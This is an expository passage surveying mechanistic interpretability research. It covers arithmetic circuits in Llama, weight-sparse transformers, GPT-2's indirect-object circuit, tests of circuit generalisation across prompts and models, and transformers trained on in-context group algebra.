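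The researchers showed this by finding the part of the layer 18 activations that held the sum and swapping it between prompts. Putting the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Putting the sum from the August question into an unrelated addition made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, perhaps because months never require a hundreds digit. Two questions whose answer was March gave different numbers, 3 and 15, so the model hadn't yet taken the remainder after dividing by 12 at this layer. Swaps from months to addition gave the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

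In that layer, 28 neurons, 0.2% of the MLP, make most of the layer's contribution to these sums. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling the rest of the layer's neurons instead reduced it to 86%. The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster computes the sum's position on its own circle. For 18 + 4, the cluster with period 5 gives position 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Individually, the neurons look like heuristics. For example, one is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum. Disabling it and its partner for even sums shifts the model's probability to neighbouring answers.

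This work also hints at how the sum's helix forms. A neuron in Llama multiplies two signals. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one signal from each number being added, and the Clock's identities require products of this kind. On plain addition, however, both signals depended on both numbers. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and didn't trace how 14 becomes February. To steer answers along the circles, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the model relies on more than the circles.

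Like the toy networks, Llama uses waves at several periods and does a kind of modular addition within each cluster. The particular periods differ, however. They depended on the random starting weights in the toy networks, while in Llama they all divide 100, presumably because people write numbers in base ten. Studies reviewed in *Close enough?* (2026) found similar waves across several model families, as well as separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds. Nobody has found one short algorithm that accounts for all of a language model's addition.

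### Training models to have small circuits

Toy networks are readable because they do only one thing. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make a language model readable by removing most of its connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. When each neuron has few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept over many of its parts or use one neuron in many unrelated computations.

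Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that still did the task well when everything else was frozen at its average value. The parts were small, such as single neurons or single entries in the residual stream, whereas many earlier circuits consisted of whole attention heads. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

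In the clearest example, a circuit with 12 parts and nine connections closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value, so it attends to the opening mark rather than the text in between and copies the type of mark to the end of the string. These components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, which makes Gao and colleagues hopeful that someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

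Another circuit tracks a variable's type. Code might define a variable called "current" as either a set or a string, and the model later has to predict whether ".add" or "+=" follows its name. When the variable is defined, a head in layer 4 copies the name "current" onto the token that shows the type. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 attends to the token carrying the copied name and copies the type to the new position. An induction circuit uses much the same two steps. Linking the name to the type is also a simple case of binding. Gao and colleagues understood this circuit only in part, and its attention channels have about 100 connections.

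A third circuit, which decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, led to a prediction about dense models. One head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over ten tokens but 0.05 over 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in ten tokens. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and both it and dense models of similar ability did.

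Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. Removing more weights makes circuits smaller but the model less capable. Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They explained by hand only three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple.

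Since people mostly use dense models, the team also took an existing dense model and trained sparse models to match its computations. Linear maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations at every layer, and the training rewards mixtures of the two models that still predict well. The researchers then changed the part of a sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. Because training had pushed the sparse model to resemble the dense one, the results don't show that the two would have developed the same circuits independently.

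Other evidence suggests that the resemblance is partial. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) makes the attention connections of trained models sparse. In GPT-2, the heads and connections that were important before this change overlapped with those important afterward more than chance would predict, but only to a limited extent, including on the John-and-Mary sentence. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies models with about 416 million parameters, trained on steps in computer-checked proofs, with up to 90% of their weights set to zero. As its title suggests, the method of comparison can affect whether two models seem to share a circuit.

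The small circuits may not describe even the sparse models correctly. The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results of Gao and colleagues but presents evidence that the circuits differ from what the models compute. The search selects for any small set of parts that does the task, so it could find a set that does the task in isolation but differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues accept that freezing parts at their average is an imperfect test, and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because a prediction based on it held in the full model.

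Sparse training seems to make the weights themselves easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. But researchers may not always need to retrain a model to get small circuits. Arora and colleagues, who found the hundred-neuron circuit for verb agreement, showed that the neurons of dense models give circuits as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders.

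### When a toy finding transfers

These findings are too few and too carefully chosen to show how often toy findings transfer, but they suggest that transfer depends partly on what else the language model has learned. Text is full of repetition, so attention heads that copy help a model predict it. Text also contains many decimal numbers but relatively few sums about months. To find the month eight months after June, a model that can already add 6 and 8 only needs a way to turn 14 into February, whereas a toy network trained only on months would have to learn the whole task. A toy mechanism therefore seems less likely to reappear when a language model can reuse something it has already learned to get the same answer.

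Scale can also change a mechanism's importance without removing it. Induction heads score about equally well on repeated sequences in small and large models, but they account for a smaller share of few-shot learning in the large ones. Researchers who find a familiar component in a larger model therefore have reason to measure its effect on the behaviour they want to explain in that model.

A researcher can get stronger evidence by using the toy mechanism to predict an unexpected mistake and then looking for that mistake in the larger model. The bracket experiment used this method on dense models, but two models can make the same mistake for different reasons. To show that a dense model fails for the same reason as the toy model, a researcher would still have to find the averaging head in it and show that correcting the average corrects the answer.

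## Testing a circuit outside the prompts it was found on

Researchers find a circuit in a language model by running the model on one set of prompts, usually built from a few templates. People who later cite the circuit tend to describe it as the way the model does the task. That broader claim requires tests with different wording, other tasks, other models and unfamiliar inputs. The John-and-Mary circuit is a good place to start because its discoverers tested it in more ways than usual and found some of its limits.

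### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, who receives the drink. The researchers wrote 15 templates of this kind and filled them with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

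A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out these steps. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, looking at each stage for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. For the patching, they used activations from sentences with three unrelated names.

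The circuit starts at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. A few induction heads supply the same information, with help from heads that track the previous token. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S stands for subject) use this information to reduce later heads' attention to John. Three "name mover" heads then attend mostly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Two other heads lower the logit of whichever name they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being too confident.

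The S-inhibition heads mostly receive a location rather than a name. Altering the recorded position did at least 88% as much damage as replacing the heads' own output. Substituting a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, but they have a different function here.

The researchers judged the circuit by three criteria, including faithfulness and minimality. To test faithfulness, they ran the circuit alone, and it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This figure is a plain ratio, without the baseline that later formulas subtract. Minimality requires every head to contribute, and each one did, though some accounted for only about 1% of the logit difference.

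The third criterion, completeness, requires the circuit to include everything the model uses for the task. To check this, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the full model then performs better, it must be using parts that the circuit lacks. When they disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, which then passed the test when they removed heads at random or one class at a time. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The heads in these sets usually had no obvious connection with one another.

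The way the researchers disabled heads also limits what the circuit explains. They replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template with other names. These averages still carried information about the sentence's grammar, which the circuit could use. The circuit can therefore explain why the model predicts "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it predicts a name at all.

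Wang and colleagues also used the algorithm to predict a failure. Between the trip to the store and John's gift, they added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day". Both names then appear twice, so crossing out repeated names leaves neither. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors.

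The prediction was right about the direction of the effect, but the three steps give no reason to expect better than 50% accuracy on these prompts, and GPT-2 Small still got more than three quarters of them right. The circuit's heads may do something that the three steps leave out, they may behave differently on the new prompts, or other parts of the model may help. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their analysis didn't cover.

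By the standards of Joshi and colleagues, these experiments show an effect on the prompts tested, but they don't establish that the behaviour has one location in the model. Finding out whether the circuit also works on other prompts requires a separate test.

### Changing the wording

Rai and colleagues ran that test on a larger scale. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the John-and-Mary task, binding objects to boxes, addition, and completing a repeated sequence. The variants changed the syntax (active or passive), the complexity (two people or three) or the subject matter (names or single letters), but kept the rule that gives the answer. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each only on the tasks it was reasonably good at.

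For each variant, the researchers used 600 prompts to find a circuit and 200 others to test it. They used EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which estimates from gradients how much patching each connection would change the output, and kept the top 5% of connections. They then ran one variant's circuit on another variant's prompts and compared its faithfulness with that of the second variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the shortfall was larger than the variation they would expect from the choice of test prompts.

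| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

About three quarters of the pairs come from the task with objects and boxes, so the totals mostly describe binding. In that task, even the position of the object being asked about can matter. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for repeated sequences always transferred, so a change of wording doesn't always stop a circuit from working. The John-and-Mary circuits did worst, with only three of 21 pairs transferring both ways.

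A circuit can transfer in only one direction when one variant of a task requires all the computation the other requires, plus more. In Llama, for example, a circuit found mostly on sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for two numbers didn't work on three. One-way transfer can also happen when two different mechanisms share some parts. The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked on the other variant are the best evidence that a model handles variants of one task differently.

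Successful transfer supports a claim about the variants tested, so testing more of them can support a broader one. A failure is harder to interpret. It shows that the connections in one circuit aren't enough for the other prompts, but the model might still follow the same steps there using different heads.

### One faithful circuit with two mechanisms

Testing a circuit on a mixture of prompts can hide these differences. Rai and colleagues showed this by deliberately mixing two unrelated tasks, addition and objects in boxes, in equal parts. They searched the mixture for a single circuit in Llama and compared it with the circuits they had found for each task alone:

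| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on objects in boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Objects in boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each of the two separate circuits is nearly useless on the other's task, so the model must do the tasks in very different ways. Yet the circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Someone who saw only the bottom row might conclude that Llama uses one mechanism for both.

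The connections in the mixed circuit show why this would be a mistake. Of these, 28% also appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the circuit for objects, and 2% in neither. The search had combined two circuits because it averages scores over all the prompts, so a connection that matters a great deal for half of them can still rank near the top.

The same thing could happen by accident when a dataset for a single task contains prompts that the model handles in different ways. Rai and colleagues suggest sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their program scores every connection on each prompt separately, groups prompts with similar scores and finds a circuit for each group. When they mixed prompts from two tasks, the program separated them perfectly without labels showing which task each prompt came from.

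Within a single task the results were weaker. For the seven pairs whose circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, the program put most prompts from the two variants in different groups. But the resulting circuits clearly divided the work between the two variants in only four pairs, and random grouping also gave some sign of this division in two pairs. For the other pairs, the program was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers therefore treat the groups as untested hypotheses about where the mechanism changes.

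### Comparing the circuits of different tasks

A circuit can pass every test on its own task without being specific to that task. Most tasks in a language model need some of the same basic processing, so a model that loses it will fail at addition and at most other tasks too. Li and Subramani looked for this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the John-and-Mary task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions.

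They measured two properties. The first, consistency, is how much of a circuit recurs from one prompt to the next. For each of 1,000 prompts, they defined the prompt's circuit as the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of every component that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits. They scored consistency as reuse, the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 50 components and 40 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 80%.

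The second property, specificity, is how much more accuracy a model loses on a task when researchers disable that task's circuit than when they disable another task's. Suppose a model loses 60 percentage points of accuracy on addition when they disable the addition circuit, and an average of 45 points on addition when they instead disable the circuit for one of the other five tasks. The specificity gap is then 60 − 45 = 15 points. A gap near zero means that disabling another task's circuit reduces accuracy about as much, on average.

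The researchers scored parts of the network with two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which use different backward calculations. They did the whole analysis at both the component scale (attention heads and whole MLP layers) and the neuron scale (individual MLP neurons).

| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
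| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components recur reliably but give little information about the task, partly because circuits for different tasks contain many of the same MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits EAP-IG found for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended far more to the start of the text than to the rest of the prompt. Removing the parts that a circuit didn't share with another task's circuit usually harmed its own task no more than other tasks. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its unshared parts were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

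Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur across prompts. The 10% quota may make recurrence look lower than it is. The quota admits between about 23,000 and 35,000 neurons per prompt in these models, so the 3.9% that recur still number roughly 900 to 1,400. Arora and colleagues needed only about a hundred neurons to control verb agreement in a larger model, so many of those that fill the quota may hardly matter. The recurring neurons did matter on most tasks. On the John-and-Mary task, however, removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, so its neurons evidently weren't necessary.

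The circuits in Li and Subramani's study differed more between scoring methods than between tasks. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared parts divided by the number that appear in either circuit. At the component scale, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A claim that two tasks share a circuit is hard to assess without also measuring the overlap between unrelated tasks.

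In Joshi and colleagues' terms, if disabling the addition circuit makes addition fail, that supports the claim that the model needs the circuit for addition. The claim that the circuit is specific to addition is stronger, and it requires evidence that disabling the circuit harms other tasks less.

### Different circuits for the same algorithm

Circuits vary a lot with the prompt and the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this means the model's mechanism varies too, using a task in which only the input words change. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to produce D. The researchers divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the model's training text, and added a control set drawn from all four bands. For each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters,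 they found three circuits per set, each from a fresh sample of words, making 75 circuits in total.

ACDC found the circuits by removing each connection whose loss barely changed the output. In the largest model, circuits from different word-frequency bands had an average connection overlap of only 0.37, which made them seem specialised. But repeated searches within the same band gave an overlap of just 0.39, so a researcher who ran one search per band would have mistaken most of this variation for an effect of word frequency.

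The circuits were largely interchangeable in use. The researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five sets of circuits, then added those that appeared for only one band. In the largest model, adding these seemingly specialised connections raised accuracy by about 76 percentage points on that band and 73 points on the others. In every model except the smallest, connections that appeared in at least three of the five sets were enough for nearly all of the performance, and swapping activations between prompts from different bands made the model give the answer that matched the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

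So different circuits can implement the same algorithm. A model often has several routes that can carry the same information, and a search that removes everything unnecessary has to keep one and discard others. Small differences in the prompts can determine which one it keeps. The connections that kept reappearing tended to belong to heads that track the previous token and, in most of the models, to induction heads, which suggests that the shared algorithm is the familiar copying algorithm.

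A null result like this is only informative if the tests could have found a difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training, depending on a cue. In six of these networks, direct experiments confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. The researchers also found broad transfer between word-frequency bands on a subject–verb agreement task. They didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component, and their method could miss very small effects.

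This doesn't overturn the findings of Rai and colleagues, because they judged variants by whether circuits transferred. They couldn't have relied on overlap alone, since the median overlap was nearly the same for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and pairs that transferred in one (0.55). In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words also worked better on common words (92% accuracy) than circuits for common words did on rare ones (72%), apparently because the circuits for rare words were larger. Size can't explain the one-way transfers between task variants, because those circuits all had the same share of the model's connections.

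Joshi and colleagues would call the interchangeable circuits an equivalence class, a set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet near. A researcher can say that all the interchangeable circuits carry out the copying mechanism, but has no grounds for calling any one of them the mechanism.

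Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits makes them look better than they are. If a head has 50 outgoing connections and the circuit includes only one, this looser test leaves all 50 working, while a stricter test leaves only the one. In the largest model, the connections common to all five sets scored 85 percentage points higher on the looser test. The 87% faithfulness of the original John-and-Mary circuit was also measured by keeping or disabling whole heads, so it doesn't show that the connections in the diagram are the ones the model needs.

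### Changing the model

A finding about one model can't carry over to another in every detail. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so "the third head in layer 9" may do one thing in GPT-2 Small and something unrelated in a copy trained from different starting weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, therefore asks what it would mean for two models to have the same circuit, and proposes five ways in which they might correspond:

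| Kind of correspondence | What the two models would share |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some component in each does the same job |
| Developmental | The component appears at a similar point in training |
| Positional | It sits at a similar depth in the network |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | Its weights or activations have a similar geometry |

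A finding can generalise in some of these ways and not in others. Induction heads generalise in most of them. They appear in models of many sizes, at a similar stage of training and a similar relative depth, and they always work with a head that attends to the previous token.

Trott tested the developmental and positional kinds on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia networks of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with each size trained from nine random starts. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or some two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step fitted the strongest head in every network very closely. Larger models developed these heads somewhat earlier, and their strongest heads ended up attending to the previous token more consistently. The heads' positions varied much more, even between networks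 that differed only in their starting weights.

A researcher who knows when these heads appear in one Pythia network can predict fairly well when they will appear in another, but less well where. This is an easy case, since the networks share a design and training data and the behaviour is among the simplest that attention heads show. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't establish what the networks use them for.

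Evidence about the more complicated John-and-Mary circuit is mixed. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuit's algorithm stayed stable during the training of Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, while the components that carried it out changed. But when Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from the model they had explained, some of the heads that most affected the answer attended to neither name. A description of what the three steps do may therefore hold in more models than a list of heads does, but researchers have to check it in each model.

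### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers would most like to use a circuit to predict what a model will do on untested inputs. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, proposes using changes in the circuit as a warning. The idea is that a model that has learned a general rule should process easy and hard versions of a task the same way. If it uses a separate method for each input length, there must be some length for which it has no method.

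To measure this, Sun gives every connection e an importance score,

c(e) = average of [loss without e − loss of the full model]

and ranks the connections by their scores on each version of the task. Stability is the average correlation between these rankings, with 1 meaning that every version ranks the connections in the same order. Because every connection keeps its score, nobody has to decide where the circuit ends.

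Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, with one to eight digits in each number, which gives 64 versions of the task. These fell into about five families, including one for sums with a longer first number and another for sums with a longer second number. A model that had learned that a + b equals b + a should treat these two the same way, but Gemma did better when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%.

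High stability isn't always desirable. In a Boolean expression whose only operator is "not", brackets make no difference, so a model should process "not (True)" and "not True" the same way. Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used measurably different circuits for the two forms, and its accuracy fell by 40% when Sun added brackets. Once the expression contains "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not (False and False)" is true, while "not False and False" is false. A good model should process those two differently. Phi-1.5 did, and its accuracy was much steadier.

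Sun finds that unstable circuits correlate with poor results but doesn't show that one causes the other. The number of families also depends on the threshold. With a looser threshold, all 64 kinds of addition belong to a single family, and with a strict enough one, each forms its own. Sun acknowledges that two different circuits may carry out the same procedure, as the copying circuits did in the Pythia models. Instability is therefore a good reason to test a model on the versions of a task where it occurs, but it can't replace that testing.

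A simplified description of a mechanism may stop matching the model even when the mechanism stays the same. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten levels deep. They simplified the second attention layer, as analysts often do, by keeping only the few dimensions of its queries and keys that varied most. Four dimensions were enough for the simplified network to give nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns.

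The original network was still almost perfect on new patterns, but the simplified one often disagreed with it, so an analyst who trusted the simplification would have underestimated the network. Another simplification made the layer attend only to its highest-scoring position. It matched the original on new patterns within the usual depth but was slightly more accurate at greater depths, so an analyst who trusted it would have overestimated the network there.

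Friedman and colleagues found a similar problem in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the simplified models matched the originals less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The mismatch grew most on predictions that follow something like an algorithm, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the code, and less on spaces and keywords. To repeat a name, the model has to attend to exactly the right place, whereas many local clues can help predict a space, so simplifying one head does little harm there.

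In the code models, the worst case was a head that seemed to work like an induction head. With that head simplified, the model's predictions of repeated names matched the original model's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the unfamiliar languages. This mismatch is awkward for research on narrow tasks, because researchers choose algorithmic tasks partly in the hope that simple descriptions will fit them. The experiments used small models and simplified only one part at a time, and the researchers who ran them suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the mismatch worse. Joshi and colleagues would accept a claim about the inputs on which someone has compared the description with the model, but would ask for a reason to expect it to hold on other inputs.

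## Analysing tasks in which symbols get their meaning from the prompt

Researchers can start analysing modular addition from the embeddings, but they cannot start there when a symbol's meaning changes from one prompt to the next.

A group with three elements works like addition modulo 3. Its elements can be labelled p, q and r without specifying which is which. A prompt might begin "pq=r, pr=p" and then ask for "pp=". In a group, combining p with three different elements has to give three different results. Since pq and pr give r and p, pp must be q. If the prompt begins "pq=q, pr=r" instead, the same reasoning gives p.

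No embedding of p can store the answer to "pp=" when the letters p, q and r stand for the numbers 0, 1 and 2, added modulo 3, in an order that changes between prompts. There are six possible assignments. The answer is p in two of these, q in two and r in two, so a network that didn't use the facts in the prompt could do no better than chance. The network also doesn't have to determine which number each letter stands for. After "pq=r, pr=p", r must be 0, and the answer is q whether p is 1 and q is 2 or the other way round.

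*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) states this property formally. In such a task, relabelling the tokens of a valid sequence gives another valid sequence, so a model has to learn how tokens relate to each other and can ignore which tokens they are. When symbols have fixed meanings, not every relabelling keeps sequences valid. For example, only 112 of the ways to relabel the numbers from 0 to 112 keep every sum modulo 113 true.

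### Algebra with random letters

In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems of this kind. For each training sequence, they picked one or more groups at random and gave every element its own letter from a set of 16. They then wrote 200 facts such as "pq=r" in those letters and trained the network to predict each next token. The groups and letter assignments changed between sequences, so a letter that stood for 0 in one sequence might stand for a quarter turn in another.

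The groups had between three and ten elements. Some were cyclic, meaning they work like addition modulo some number. The others were dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square or a pentagon. In a dihedral group the order of two moves can matter, so "ab" and "ba" may have different answers. The researchers most closely analysed a network with four layers and eight attention heads per layer.

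Near the end of a 200-fact sequence, a network can answer about 90% of questions by copying an earlier fact. The researchers therefore also tested it on questions where neither the fact nor its reversed version had appeared. With enough facts in the prompt, it was almost always right. It did about as well on three eight-element groups that it had never seen in training.

### Several algorithms, one answer

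This accuracy doesn't show which method the network uses, because ordinary sequences often allow several at once. After "pq=q, pr=r", it could get "pp=p" by eliminating q and r. It could also infer that p leaves every element unchanged, including itself, as 0 does in addition. If "pp=p" had appeared earlier in the prompt, it could copy the answer.

Todd and colleagues considered five algorithms that might solve a question "xy=":

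- Verbatim copying finds an earlier "xy=z" and repeats z.
- Commutative copying finds "yx=z" and repeats z.
- Identity recognition notices from a fact such as "zy=z" that y changes nothing, and answers x.
- Closure-based cancellation lists the letters in the same group as x and y, then removes every answer already taken by a fact with x on the left or y on the right.
- Associative composition chains facts together. From "gd=y", "xg=f" and "fd=z", it follows that xy = x(gd) = (xg)d = fd = z.

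The researchers built a separate set of test sequences for each algorithm, with the facts that algorithm needs. The set for commutative copying left out exact duplicates of the final fact, and the sets for the last three algorithms left out both duplicates and reversed versions. The researchers also wrote a program for each algorithm and ran the programs in the order above on 2,000 ordinary sequences and 2,000 in which copying was impossible. Each program got credit only for questions the earlier ones couldn't solve. The coverage figures below are averages over prompts with different numbers of facts, and the last column gives the network's accuracy on the test sequences with 50 facts.

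| Algorithm | Share of ordinary sequences solved | Share solved when copying is impossible | Network's accuracy on the matching test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | 67.9% | – | 100% |
| Commutative copying | 12.1% | – | 98% |
| Identity recognition | 4.2% | 28.7% | 99% |
| Closure-based cancellation | 2.7% | 39.1% | 97% |
| Associative composition | 3.6% | 16.9% | 60% |
| All five algorithms | 90.4% | 84.7% | |
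| The network | 92.4% | 87.3% | |

Together, the five algorithms solve nearly as many sequences as the network does, but the network might solve those sequences in other ways. Associativity is the weakest part of the account. The network got only about 60% of the associative questions right, and 40% when the prompt contained 200 facts. When the researchers varied the number of layers, two networks that both scored 99.4% on questions without copying scored 86% and 52% on associative ones, so a network can do the task well without being good at associativity.

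Without associativity, identity recognition and cancellation cover 67.8% of the sequences in which copying is impossible, almost 20 percentage points less than the network solves. Part of this gap may come from guessing. A network that has ruled out all but two letters will guess right half the time, but the coverage figures don't include those correct guesses.

### Testing each mechanism by intervention

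Todd and colleagues then intervened on the network to see how it carries out the four algorithms it does well. To study copying, they saved each attention head's output at the final equals sign of a sequence that repeated the needed fact, then patched these outputs one head at a time into sequences where copying was impossible. One head in the last layer raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. This head attends to the answer of the matching fact and raises its logit, much as an induction head would.

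The same head does the commutative copying, with an average effect of 0.48. If the prompt contains "ck=f" but not "kc=f", the head uses "ck=f" to answer "kc=". It does this even in dihedral groups, where reversing the letters can change the answer. In those groups, the token whose logit the head raised most matched the token it attended to in 97% of cases, but matched the correct answer in only 32.5%. When the researchers inserted a false "kc=j" into a prompt that also contained "kc=f", the head raised the logits of both j and f. Other mechanisms have to compensate for these errors.

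Identity recognition has two parts. Suppose the question is "ea=" and e is the identity, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged. One head raises the logits of both e and a. The copying head, which has a different function here, attends to earlier facts showing that e is the identity and lowers e's logit, leaving a as the answer.

To test this, the researchers used the two clusters formed by the last attention layer's outputs, one for questions that include the identity and one for all others. They took 5,000 questions without the identity and pushed the layer's output towards the identity cluster. The network then answered with one of the question's own letters 99.2% of the time, and the two letters had nearly equal logits. Adding a false fact that made the left letter look like the identity led the network to choose the right letter 96.1% of the time, and a false fact about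 the right letter led it to choose the left one 79.6% of the time. A false identity fact on its own usually caused the network to answer incorrectly, but pushing the output away from the identity cluster restored the correct answer in 97% of cases.

Cancellation uses two sets of letters. The closure contains the letters in the same group as those in the question, and the cancelled set contains the answers that earlier facts have ruled out. After "pq=r, pr=p", the closure for "pp=" is p, q and r, and the cancelled set is r and p, which leaves q.

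If the network represents the closure and the cancelled set separately, we should be able to move one without the other. Suppose one prompt has the closure {a, b, c, d} and the cancelled set {a, b, c}, so its answer is d. A second prompt has the closure {a, b, c, e} and the cancelled set {a, b, e}, so its answer is c. Moving only the second prompt's closure into the first prompt should change the answer to e, which is not the answer to either original prompt.

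Todd and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional subspace of the last attention layer's output to carry the closure in swaps like this one. The network gave the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. A separate subspace for the cancelled set worked almost as well when they excluded questions about the identity. With them included, it reached only about 75%, which supports the view that the network handles identity questions differently.

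These results need some caution because the subspace was trained to produce exactly this effect. The account is more convincing because the same search failed at most other places in the network, and because some heads appear to perform part of the computation. One head attends mainly to the answers of facts that share the question's left letter, another does the same for the right letter, and both lower the logits of those answers.

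### The order in which skills appear

Like the modular-addition networks, these networks improved suddenly on unseen questions. This jump was one of several stages, which came in much the same order across training runs.

The networks first learned where the equals signs and commas go. Next they learned closure, answering with a letter from the right group, and began to raise the logits of both letters in a question. Raising both is enough to get about half of the identity questions right. Verbatim copying came next, with a sharp fall in loss, and then commutative copying. Identity recognition and cancellation then improved gradually and together. Todd and colleagues suggest that they improved together because both depend on lowering the logits of wrong answers, but they haven't shown that the two share components. Associativity came last and remained incomplete.

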